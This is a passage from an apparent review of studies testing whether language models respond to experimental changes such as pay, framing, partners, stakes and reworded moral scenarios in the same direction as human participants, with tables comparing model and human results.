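They found a similar pattern when they compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen models from before and after instruction tuning, the part of training that teaches a model to follow requests. At temperature 0, 25 of 48 bids were lower after tuning, but the number of human-like responses rose only from 2 to 5 out of 42. At temperature 0.7, that number fell from 3 to 1. Tuning therefore made the bids look more cautious without reliably making the models respond to changes as people are thought to.

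### Promising pay

Economists often measure effort with simple tasks, such as adding numbers or counting zeros in a table, and vary how much participants earn. In *What Motivates Effort?* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope had thousands of online workers alternately press two keys for ten minutes. Workers pressed more when they earned more per point.

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, with 20 attempts at each. Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised $0.50 for every correct answer and 68.1% when it stated that there was no payment. In two further versions, the prompt told the model that it was a human participant, and accuracy was 68.6% with or without the promise of pay. Each version produced 3,680 answers, so promising pay is unlikely to raise average accuracy by more than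 about 3 points.

Four of the eight tasks were too easy for promised pay to help much, so the average over all eight could hide an effect on the harder ones. Every model got every addition right, and average accuracy was at least 90% on number pairs, letter decoding and number sequences. But promised pay had no consistent effect on the hard tasks either, although the models had plenty of room to improve. They solved only 25% of the sudokus, counted the zeros correctly in 27% of the tables and copied 37% of the strings of symbols. For a single model and task, most differences were within 10 percentage points, or two answers out of 20, and they went in both directions.

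The lack of real payment is a bigger problem for the comparison with people. DellaVigna and Pope paid their workers the bonus, while Belotti and colleagues only promised it, and a model has no obvious use for $0.50. People might also ignore a bonus they knew was imaginary. The two studies therefore don't test the same intervention, and *Artificial Effort* has no human arm to show how people respond to a promise without payment.

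Belotti and colleagues explain their result by arguing that a model has no effort to adjust, because each question sets off a fixed computation. This is too strong for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering and can vary its length. But the experiment allowed little variation, because the researchers capped the whole output, including reasoning, at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and set reasoning effort to "high" where they could. A model with a higher token limit might behave differently.

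Whatever the cause, a researcher who used these prompts to simulate participants would have predicted that a bonus has almost no effect on human accuracy.

### Describing the same gamble differently

Changing the frame of a choice means rewording it without changing the possible outcomes. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models with the classic example, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In one question, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a 50% chance of another $1,000 and a certain $500. In the other, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500. In both questions, the safe option leaves the person with $1,500, and the gamble leaves either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the safe option when the question is about gains and the gamble when it is about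 losses.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people who faced the same gambles. Few studies of individual choice include a matched human group. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 barely reacted to whether a gamble involved gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1, which usually answer without long reasoning, reacted more strongly than people did. The human response fell between those of the two groups, so an average over all the models could look more human than any one of them. Comparisons of related open models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the two groups.

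The researchers also correlated each model's choices with people's across all versions of the gambles. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with people, at 0.42. The leading reasoning models were much closer to a hypothetical player who always picks the gamble with the higher expected payoff. Their correlations with that player ranged from 0.86 to 1, compared with 0.14 for people. The researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected payoffs, so these figures probably exaggerate how much models and people differ in everyday choices.

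In another change, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of past outcomes. Participants saw what a gamble had paid in 20 or 100 earlier rounds, rather than the probability that it would pay $100. This moved people's choices closer to those that maximize expected payoff, but moved all the models' choices further away. The models' shift was modest for the leading reasoning models and large for the conversational ones.

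This is a sign reversal, yet the same change brought the models' choices closer to people's. People's choices started far from those of a payoff-maximizing player and moved toward them, while the models' choices, especially those of the reasoning models, started closer and moved away. A tester who measured only how similar the choices were would have seen an improvement and missed the opposite responses.

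GPT-4.1 illustrates how a match with human behavior can disappear. Ge and colleagues fitted a formula to the choices. One number in the formula measures how consistently someone picks the better of two gains, and another does the same for losses. A value near zero means the choices are almost random.

| | Stated odds: gains | Stated odds: losses | Past outcomes: gains | Past outcomes: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
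| People | 96 | 0.01 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 39 |

When given stated odds, both people and GPT-4.1 were decisive about gains and close to random about losses. When given past outcomes instead, people treated gains and losses alike, but GPT-4.1 became decisive about losses and almost random about gains. The exact values deserve little weight because 0.01 was the lowest value the fit allowed and the formula described GPT-4.1's choices only moderately well. The study also used only three basic pairs of gambles, which is too few to show how common such reversals are.

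### Surprises and viral stocks

People also respond to what happens during an experiment. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had 110 people and two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, make the same choice 100 times. Each person did one of four tasks. After every choice, the participant was shown the results of both options. In one task, option A always gives 0 points, while option B gives 1 point nine times out of ten and otherwise loses 10. B loses 0.1 points per round on average, but people chose it 71% of the time. Gemini's average was very close to people's, at 74%, when each prompt listed all the earlier rounds.

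The match disappeared when the researchers examined what happened after a surprise, the occasional loss of 10 points. The computer drew the payoffs at random, so each surprise works like a small intervention. For people, the chance of switching to the other option in the next round was:

| Option just chosen | After B paid 1 point | After B lost 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| B | 22% switched to A | 33% switched to A |
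| A | 48% switched to B | 58% switched to B |

People who had just lost 10 points on B were more likely to leave it, as expected. People who had chosen A and avoided the loss also became more likely to switch, even though B had just done badly. Psychologists call this pattern "surprise triggers change". Horowitz and Plonsky report that neither model showed it, but they give no figures for the models.

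The models mostly chose whichever option had paid more in the previous round. Averaged over the four tasks, this rule matched 67% of people's choices and 78% to 91% of the models', depending on the model and how the history was presented. Since B pays more than A in nine rounds out of ten, following the rule means choosing B most of the time. The models therefore appeared to neglect rare losses, as people do, but for a different reason. After a 10-point loss, the models avoided B for one round and then largely returned to it. People's avoidance of B was weakest three rounds after the loss and then slowly grew again.

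Both models date from 2024, and a current reasoning model might well calculate the average payoffs. The prompts also contained no instruction to imitate people. The study is good evidence that a close match in averages can hide a different response to change, but weaker evidence about what today's models would do.

The largest reported reversal in this group of studies concerns stock trading. Earlier research found that investors tend to buy more of a stock when it suddenly attracts attention. In Garcia's (2026) *Too Smart to be Human*, simulated investors traded for 252 days while some stocks went viral, and the attention reduced their buying by 45%. *Online Appendix 1* documents an experiment of the same design, in which GPT-4.1 mini made the trading decisions for 96 simulated investors, each with one of six personalities. Mentions of two stocks popular with small investors, AMC and GameStop,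 jumped from a few hundred to at least 45,000. This attention began on day 60 for a third of the simulated investors, on day 120 for another third, and never for the rest.

Garcia attributes the fall mainly to skepticism about hype, but the design allows other explanations. One of the six personalities was instructed to avoid viral stocks, so it may have just been following that instruction. Trading costs also seem to have risen along with the attention. Buying hardly changed among the investors whose prompt described them as following the crowd and fearing missing out, and 61.1% of their explanations for not trading mentioned a jump in costs. People might also buy less if trading became more expensive.

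The largest fall, 9.85 percentage points, came from the personality that was supposed to buy only stable companies. Its prompt already told it to avoid AMC and GameStop, so a general rise in costs explains the change in its buying better than skepticism about those two stocks does. The experiment also had no human participants. The result is a possible sign reversal, and a version with constant trading costs and human participants would test this much better.

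Other market simulations had more mixed results. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), simulated traders reviewed their results every ten trading days and decided whether to change their trading style. Their decisions only partly matched theories of how investors behave, including the theory that people stick with their current style after losing money because they dislike losses.

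### Changes that move models as they move people

Research on shopping gives clearer cases of models responding in the same direction as people. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between a standard and a better, more expensive version of 100 kinds of product, such as chef's knives. Before each choice, the prompt suggested either buying for pleasure, for instance as a treat after a small reward, or making a practical purchase for no special reason. Earlier research found that people are more likely to choose the premium product when thinking about pleasure and the standard one when thinking practically.

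All 12 models moved in that direction. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after a suggestion of pleasure as after a practical one. Describing the purchase as a treat rather than an ordinary purchase had the largest effect, raising the share of premium choices by 248%. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account had the smallest effect, raising the share by 36%.

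Sun and colleagues then tested a theory of why people respond this way, which holds that thinking of a purchase as a pleasure makes people care less about price and more about quality. They varied the premium product's price and quality for ten of the models under five kinds of background, to see whether the models' sensitivity to price and quality also changed. Both sensitivities changed as the theory predicts in 26% of the combinations of model and background, and both changed the opposite way in 12%. In the remaining 62%, only one changed as predicted.

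If each sensitivity were equally likely to rise or fall, 25% of the combinations would get both directions right by chance. But the models did not choose at random. Doubling the premium product's relative price made them 15 percentage points less likely to choose it, and doubling its relative quality made them 44 points more likely to.

A shop could use such a model to guess that describing a knife as a treat will increase sales of expensive knives, but should not use it to guess whether customers who think of the knife as a treat will accept a higher price. Even the first guess calls for caution, because Sun and colleagues took the human response from theory and earlier studies and did not ask people the same questions.

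Bini and colleagues provide evidence that models' preferences became more human-like as the models improved. They asked 12 models 16 classic questions, 100 times each. Six of the questions concern preferences, including the pair about gains and losses. A model's answer to that pair counts as human-like only if it takes the safe option with gains and the gamble with losses, so the score measures how the model responds to the change in wording. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the newer Claude 3 Haiku to three, the larger Claude 3 Opus to four, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to five.

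The other ten questions concern beliefs, such as estimates of probability, and people commonly get them wrong. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten, while the more advanced Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on all ten. As models advanced, they therefore became less like people on these questions, although they became more like people on the earlier ones.

These questions appear in famous papers and textbooks, so a better model may just remember more of the published answers. Bini and colleagues found a statistically significant increase in human-like preferences when they compared newer models with older ones, but not when they compared larger models with smaller ones of the same generation. The newest models they tested were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3. Ge and colleagues tested later models on gambles that resembled the classic ones without copying them, and the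 reasoning models they tested hardly reacted to gains and losses. The trend toward human preferences may therefore have ended, or reversed, when developers began training models to reason, but the two studies used different questions and scoring, so comparing them cannot show whether it did.

Bini and colleagues also repeated a forecasting experiment in which participants see a chart of past values and predict later ones. Each value is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus random noise. People overestimate ρ, so they expect a high or low value to last longer than it does. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, unlike people, made nearly correct predictions one step ahead, but they overestimated ρ when predicting five steps ahead. People's errors also grow when they predict further ahead, so the models responded to the change in the same direction as people, despite starting from a different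 baseline.

A second change in the same experiment had the opposite result. When the prompt described the type of process that generated the numbers, the three models began to overestimate ρ in their one-step predictions too, which made their forecasts look more like people's. But the same kind of information had made no difference to people in the original experiment.

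## Experiments with other players: changing partners, payoffs and opponents

When a game has other players, a change in the situation can affect how people play by changing what they expect the others to do. For example, people might cooperate less with a stranger because they don't expect to meet again. Some of the earliest claims that chatbots behave like people also came from studies of games, although most of those claims were based on a single version of each game.

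### The "random human" claim

In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play six classic games and compared them with 88,595 people, mostly students, who played the same games on a teaching platform. They reported that GPT-4 was statistically indistinguishable from a random human. In each round of their test, they compared one action from the chatbot with one from a randomly chosen person, and the action more common among people won. The test therefore rewards typical choices, since a player that always made the most common human choice could never lose. Averaged over the games, GPT-4 won or tied more often than a second random person did, and GPT-3.5 did so less often.

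GPT-4 matched people poorly in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players earn the most together if both cooperate, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round in 91.7% of sessions, compared with 45.1% of people.

Two of the games differ mainly in one rule. In the dictator game, one player divides $100 and the other has to accept the result. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, and then neither gets anything. People offered more when the other player could refuse, and so did GPT-3.5, although it failed the test overall. GPT-4 did at least about as well as a random human in each game taken separately, but it offered exactly half in both, so it didn't respond to the change in the rule.

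Mei and colleagues also changed the wording and context of some games. GPT-3.5 gave away more in the dictator game when the prompt asked for an explanation or mentioned that a game host was present. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4 would usually accept as little as $1 when told it was a mathematician, but mostly demanded $50 when told it was a legislator. The researchers didn't test these changes on people, so we can't tell which shifts are human-like.

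The two chatbots moved in opposite directions in the trust game, in which one player invests money, the amount triples, and a second player decides how much to return. As the possible investment grew, GPT-4 went from returning twice the investment to returning one and a half times, while GPT-3.5 tended to become more generous, so at most one of them can have changed as people do. Mei and colleagues call this part of their work "far from systematic" and suggest comparing such changes with how context affects people.

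Their data include one reaction with a human comparison. When the other player defected in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 switched to defecting in every session where it had started by cooperating, and so did most people who had cooperated. GPT-4 was far from the human baseline, but it reacted to defection in the same direction as people, and more uniformly. In later rounds, the chatbots often went back to cooperating even if the other player kept defecting.

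### Keeping or changing partners

People tend to cooperate more when they keep the same partner, because each can reward or punish the other later. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) examined whether five small open models do the same over 100 rounds. They took the human figures from an earlier experiment in which 92 people kept one partner and 96 had changing partners.

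| | Cooperation with the same partner | Cooperation with changing partners | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% | −27.6 points |
| Phi | 28.0% | 50.0% | +22.0 points |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% | −5 points |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Llama also cooperated more when partners changed, and Falcon cooperated in over 87% of rounds whether or not they changed. Phi's two rates are close to the human rates, but in the opposite conditions. Pooling the two conditions would give averages of 42.3% for people and 39.0% for Phi, which looks like a fair match.

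This evidence is weak, however, because Gao and Raffo report no significance tests and seem to have run each model only once per condition. The rounds within a run also depend on one another, so a few early defections could have lowered Phi's cooperation for the rest of the fixed-partner run. Gemma's 5-point fall could easily be chance.

The design is a bigger problem. With a fixed partner, the prompt included the history of play, and the opponent remembered it too. With changing partners, the prompt left out that history, and the opponent had no memory. People who change partners still remember earlier rounds, as do the people they meet. Phi may therefore have reacted to the missing history or to a different kind of opponent rather than to being told that its partner would change. Confirming this possible sign reversal would require many runs and a matched opponent.

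*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) allows a similar comparison on a larger scale. It simulated an experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma on two networks: a lattice of 625 players with about four neighbors each, and a network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbors each. Each player chose one action per round toward all of their neighbors, who either stayed the same or changed at random every round. The researchers tried nine open models on the lattice with fixed neighbors and continued with a version of Llama 4, because its overall cooperation was closest to people's.

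| Average cooperation | Fixed neighbors | Changing neighbors | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, lattice | 36.8% | 29.2% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 4, lattice | 29.1% | 23.8% | −5.3 points |
| People, uneven network | 40.5% | 32.2% | −8.3 points |
| Llama 4, uneven network | 31.4% | 36.1% | +4.7 points |

People cooperated less when their neighbors changed, in both networks. Llama 4 also cooperated less on the lattice, by about two thirds as much as people did, but it cooperated more on the uneven network. That opposite response brought its behavior closer to people's, from 9.1 points below them to 3.9 points above, as also happened in the gambles that Ge and colleagues tested. These averages appear to come from a single run of each simulation, so the effects might differ somewhat in another run.

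### Group outcomes and individual rules

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues mainly asked whether a group that looks human consists of players who act like humans. Llama 4's overall cooperation fell early and then leveled off, as it did among people. But the simulated players were more alike than the people were. On the lattice with fixed neighbors, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 percentage points for people and 7 for the model.

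The researchers also measured how players' likelihood of cooperating depended on how many of their neighbors had just cooperated. For people with fixed neighbors, this relation was close to a straight line, with separate lines for players who had just cooperated and those who had just defected. The model's curves were often steeper and less regular. On the lattice, the model's slope for players who had just defected had the opposite sign from people's, and its probabilities for players who had just cooperated differed from people's by 39 percentage points on average.

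Very different rules can produce the same total as long as the mix of situations stays the same. If someone added a block of players who always cooperate, the people and the simulated players around them would probably react differently from each other, because their rules differ most in how they depend on neighbors. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues didn't run this experiment, but they replaced 20% of the simulated players with players that chose at random. This reduced the average error from 39 points to 25, so random behavior explains only part of the mismatch.

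The curves aren't treatment effects, since nobody assigned the neighbors' choices. For instance, a player with many cooperating neighbors is more likely to be in an early round, when everyone cooperates more. Some of the difference between the human and simulated curves could come from such patterns rather than from how players react to their neighbors.

### Similar earnings from different bargaining

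*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared humans and models in the same bargaining games. Groups of three players traded colored chips. Everyone valued a green chip at $0.50, but each player had private values for the other colors, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players could therefore gain by swapping chips they valued little for chips they valued more. The 216 human participants received their gains in cash. Groups of GPT-4o agents then played with the same starting chips and values.

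With three colors, people achieved 59% of the group's maximum possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%, but they traded differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and others often refused. GPT-4o frequently offered more chips than it requested, sometimes at a loss to itself, and the other GPT-4o agents usually accepted.

People and GPT-4o can use different strategies under one set of rules and still respond the same way when the rules change. Suppose people normally ask for 10 chips in exchange for 10, while GPT-4o asks for 6. If a new rule leads people to ask for 8 and GPT-4o to ask for 4, their strategies still differ, but the rule has lowered both requests by 2. The difference in strategy does suggest pairing both with a hard bargainer to see which concedes more. Qian and colleagues had each player bargain only with others from its own group.

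The researchers varied the number of chip colors from two to four and randomly assigned the human groups to these versions. People and models both captured a smaller share of the possible gains as the number of colors rose. This shared direction is weak evidence that GPT-4o resembles people, because more colors make the game harder for almost any player, and a purpose-built trading program showed the same decline. A match in direction is better evidence when we would expect a system that doesn't resemble people to fail the test.

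### Larger stakes

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play the ultimatum game for amounts from $10 to $10,000, repeating each version 50 times. In the standard theory, the proposer keeps almost everything whatever the amount, but people usually offer 40% to 50%.

The models responded differently to larger amounts. Each tenfold increase in the amount lowered the share offered by about 5 points in DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral, 9 points in the large Llama model and 13 points in the small one. It raised the share by about 6 points in Gemma and made no detectable difference in GPT-5 mini. The study didn't have people play for these amounts, so it can't show which models respond as people do. But the human response can't match all three patterns, so some of the models must respond differently from people.

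The prompts also varied who was playing. The model made the offer for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either another AI or a person. Gemma's response to the stakes depended so heavily on these roles that testing one combination could give the wrong direction for another. When it played for itself against another AI, it offered about half of $10, and the share fell by 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the stakes. When it advised a person playing against an AI, the share it recommended started near zero and rose by 29 points for every tenfold increase.

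Averaging over the roles can also make a model's offers look human by coincidence. The large Llama model offered 44% on average, well within the usual human range, but Araujo and Uhlig estimate that for $10 it offered roughly 90% or more when it played for itself and 20% or less when it advised a person.

### Guessing lower than people but moving the right way

The beauty contest is the clearest case of models starting from a different level than people but changing in the same direction. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as half, wins. A player who expects the others to average 50 should guess about 25. If everyone reasons this way, the best guess is about 12.5. Repeating the reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium for any fraction below 1, but people rarely go that far.

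Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, asked five models to play under the conditions of earlier human experiments, 50 times each. One of these experiments had changed the target from one half to two thirds of the average:

| Average guess | Target: 1/2 | Target: 2/3 | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.05 | 36.73 | +9.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.72 | 16.22 | +3.50 |
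| GPT-4o | 20.42 | 22.01 | +1.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.58 | 22.24 | +2.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.17 | 14.86 | +5.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.00 | 2.80 | +0.80 |

All the models guessed lower than people, and all guessed higher when the target rose. A test of the baseline alone would have ranked Gemini second to last, ahead of only Llama, but its response to the higher target was the closest to the human one. In Goeree and Holt's paired games, by contrast, a theory fitted the baseline but missed the change.

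The spread of the answers suggests that the increases for GPT-4o and Llama could be due to chance, but that those for the other three models are too large to be explained that way. Alekseenko and colleagues also repeated the test with a reworded prompt and with a version set in a TV show. The average guesses of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o mini rose every time. With the reworded prompt, GPT-4o's average guess fell from 20.30 to 18.72 and Llama's fell from 9.84 to 6.60. GPT-4o mini was close to people in both respects with that prompt, its average guess rising from 24.80 to 33.52.

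The models' guesses shifted less than people's, and their lower initial guesses don't explain the difference. A player who starts from 50 and multiplies by the target fraction once guesses 25 for the lower target and 33.3 for the higher one, an increase of 8.3. Multiplying twice gives 12.5 and 22.2, an increase of 9.7, and multiplying three times gives an increase of 8.6. Claude's guess for the lower target is almost exactly 12.5, but its guess for the higher target is about 6 points below 22.2. Llama often reasoned all the way to the equilibrium, where a player has no reason to react to the target.

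These results also bear on Teo's theory that a model reproduces the textbook solution of a well-known game, whereas people deviate from it systematically because their reasoning is limited. If the textbook solution is the Nash equilibrium, the models should guess 0 for both targets, but three of them clearly reacted to the change. Teo allows other solutions, including ones with a limited number of reasoning steps, but with one to three steps the models' guesses should have moved by 8 to 10 points.

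### Changing the opponents

Alekseenko and colleagues checked the direction of six changes, and all five models passed every check with the original prompt. The changes were to the target or to who was playing. In the two-player version, first-year students guessed 35.57 on average and the audiences of academic conferences guessed 21.73, a difference of about 14 points. The models also guessed 4 to 18 points lower when the prompt described conference audiences.

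These are weaker tests than the change of target. Students and conference audiences are different people, so the difference between them doesn't show how the same people would respond to different opponents. The prompt also told the model that it belonged to the group and had the same knowledge and skills, so we can't separate the effect of facing sophisticated opponents from the effect of playing the role of a sophisticated person.

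The six checks also left out sadness, which people seemed to ignore. In the human experiment, sad players' guesses did not differ significantly from those of a neutral group, but all five models reacted to sadness. Four guessed higher, including Gemini, which went from 0.04 to 13.74, and GPT-4o mini guessed lower. The checks did include anger, which led people to guess higher than the neutral group and moved the models' guesses in the same direction.

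A model can match how people respond to one change without matching how they respond to another. Alekseenko and colleagues ran Llama models of five sizes, and the one with 70 billion parameters was close to people for both targets, at 28.06 and 34.08. It matched people's baseline and most of their response to the change in target, but when the two-player prompt described conference audiences instead of students, its average guess fell by only 1.1 points, from 40.20 to 39.10.

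Starting levels also vary between studies. In *Strategizing with AI*, the main models guessed lower than people. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, the agents reasoned less deeply than people and so started further from 0, but they still moved toward 0 over repeated rounds in a similar way to people.

People also respond to the kind of opponent they face. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants guessed lower in a beauty contest when they believed they were playing against ChatGPT and Claude than when they played against other people. They seem to have expected the models to reason well, but the versions used, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, both guessed 50. Because people may play differently when they know their opponent is a model, the human comparison group for a model that has been told its opponents are human must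 be people who played against other people.

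## Survey and moral-judgment experiments: changing the wording

In surveys and studies of moral judgment, the intervention is often a change of a few words. Some rewordings change the meaning. Freeing wrongfully convicted prisoners is a different act from freeing rightfully convicted ones, so an attentive rater should judge the two differently. Other rewordings keep the meaning. Asking "Do you oppose this?" instead of "Do you approve of this?" should change whether someone answers yes or no, but not their view. The gain and loss frames in the gambling studies also keep the meaning, but people still respond to the difference.

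How a model should react to a change that preserves meaning therefore depends on its role. A model simulating a participant should shift its answers as much as people do, even where people are inconsistent, while a model that gives moral advice should not shift at all.

### Thirty reworded moral scenarios

The main dispute about rewording began with a close baseline match between GPT-3.5 and people. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate 464 short moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. This suggested that a model might replace human participants in some such studies.

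Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the match depended on familiar text. They made small wording changes to 30 of the scenarios that altered their meaning. In one case they changed a single letter, so that a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". They randomly assigned 374 people in the US to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions, ten times each. They told both the people and the models that some behaviors might seem bizarre and that surprising words were not errors.

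One original scenario was "Person X worked on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners." The reworded version replaced "wrongfully" with "rightfully". People's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, an effect of −3.95. GPT-4o mini's rating went from 3.86 to 3.81, an effect of −0.05.

The results for all 30 pairs were:

| | Correlation with people: original | Correlation with people: reworded | Average size of the change in rating |
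|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur (Llama trained on psychology experiments) | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The correlations of 0.99 did not require precise predictions, because people's average rating of every original scenario was either above 2.3 or below −1.9. A rater who sorted the scenarios into good and bad, and gave every scenario in a group the same score, would also reach 0.99. Most of the reworded scenarios have average ratings between −2 and 2, where sorting is not enough and errors of the same size lower the correlation more. Some of the drop would therefore have happened even if the models had stayed equally accurate.

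A comparison with the zero reference avoids this problem. People's ratings of the original scenarios correlated at 0.54 with people's ratings of the reworded ones. GPT-4o mini's ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated with people's at 0.53, so they predicted the ranking of those scenarios no better than assuming that the new wording made no difference. Llama and Centaur did only slightly better.

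GPT-4o mini's main failure was responding too weakly, rather than in the wrong direction. The last column of the table ignores direction, but in the ratings of individual scenarios, GPT-4o mini's ratings changed in the same direction as people's in 24 of the 30 pairs. In most of these, its ratings barely changed. They changed at least half as much as people's in only four pairs, including one that replaced traps for stray cats with traps for rats. On that pair, people's ratings rose from −2.78 to 1.24, and GPT-4o mini's from −3.96 to −1.59.

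### Clearer scenarios and newer models

Several of the reworded scenarios are hard to make sense of, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten or closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that people have no stable judgment of such scenarios for a model to match. Dillion led both the 2023 study and this reply to its critics.

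The reply used 72 of the original scenarios and a new version of each. The new versions changed how much someone helped or harmed, how vulnerable the other person was, or whether the act was intentional. The researchers collected judgments from 727 people and from four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B. The models' judgments correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.98 on the original scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new versions. Their average error was only 0.08 points larger on the new versions, a difference that could be due to chance.

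The choice of scenarios is the most likely explanation for the improvement, although the prompts also differed. Better models can't be the main reason, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini were in both studies. Their correlations with people were 0.46 and 0.53 on Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios, but 0.89 and 0.94 on the new ones.

Dillion and colleagues also had people rate how confusing each scenario was. The average rating was 2.70 for Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios, 1.45 for their originals, and 1.58 for the new versions in the reply. The four models' average error was 1.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63, which was still statistically significant. Adjusting for how much people disagreed as well reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer significant.

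The first adjustment is good evidence that confusing scenarios account for part of the failure. The second is harder to interpret, partly because its 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the remaining gap could be zero or as large as the unadjusted one. People can also disagree about a scenario they understand. Of the 60 scenarios, the one about rightfully convicted prisoners divided Schröder and colleagues' participants most, though its wording is easy to understand. Adjusting for disagreement can therefore hide real failures on contested questions. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that models may do worse on harder items.

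The reply also compares the models' errors on each version, which is slightly different from measuring how they respond to the change. Suppose people rate an act 3 and its new version 2, while a model rates them 2.5 and 3. The model is never off by more than 1 point, but its rating rises when people's falls. GPT-5's typical error was about 0.95 points on the original scenarios and 1.05 on the new ones (the square roots of its mean squared errors). If the errors were in the same direction on both versions of each scenario, GPT-5 matched the change in people's ratings almost perfectly. If they were in opposite directions, it typically missed the change by about 2 points. Comparing the changes directly, and checking them against the zero reference, would show how well GPT-5 matched people's responses.

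Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalize by similarity of text, not of meaning. The reply refutes this as a general claim, since even the older models stayed close to people's ratings on coherent new scenarios. But their narrower finding still holds. GPT-4o mini missed some clear changes of meaning, and these failures could not be predicted from its near-perfect match with people's ratings on the original scenarios.

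Researchers could also avoid repeating the dispute by using a model to flag unclear scenarios before a study begins. GPT-5's estimates of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at 0.81 with people's own ratings, up from 0.31 for GPT-3.5.

### How much each feature of a story counts

Rewriting a story changes a judgment because some feature of the story matters to the reader. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much individual features matter to people and to models. It collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. For 144 stories, the question was whether someone or something caused an outcome. For the other 62, it was whether a harmful act was morally permissible. Experts labeled the features of each story, such as whether the harm was avoidable, and 25 people answered yes or no to each question.

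To estimate a feature's effect, the researchers took the average share of "yes" answers across all stories with the feature and subtracted the average across those without it. They did the same with the models' answers or probabilities of answering "yes".

The formula looks like the one for a treatment effect, but the evidence is weaker because nobody assigned the features to the stories at random. Stories with inevitable harm may also differ in other ways, such as involving more deaths. Since people and models read the same stories, a difference between the estimates for the two groups still shows that their judgments respond differently to something in the stories, though it may not be the labeled feature.

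Overall, newer models agreed with people more, but the improvement was uneven. The researchers sorted the answers to each story into "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" and counted how often a model's category matched people's. On the moral stories, agreement was 27% for a GPT-3 model with about 7 billion parameters and 42% for GPT-4. On the causal stories, it was 37% and 43%. These scores are low. Answering "ambiguous" to every moral story would have scored 47%, because people were divided on 29 of the 62. On the moral stories where people agreed, GPT-4 was clearly better than chance at telling "yes" from "no".

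Individual features gave a more mixed picture:

- **Type of norm.** People were more likely to name an event as the cause if it broke a rule than if it was merely unusual. GPT-4 and the first Claude model leaned the same way, but ChatGPT and a related GPT-3.5 model leaned strongly the opposite way.
- **Personal force.** People find harm less permissible when someone inflicts it by physical force, such as a push. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared this tendency.
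- **Side effects.** People are more accepting of harm that is a side effect than of harm that is needed to achieve the goal. No model clearly made this distinction.
- **Self-interest.** People were more accepting of an act that also saved the person doing it. GPT-4 was more accepting when the act benefited only others.

Nie and colleagues point out that we may want a model to differ from people on self-interest, so closer agreement isn't always an improvement. All these models are now several generations old, so the results matter mainly as an early case of overall agreement increasing while some of the underlying responses stayed different or reversed.

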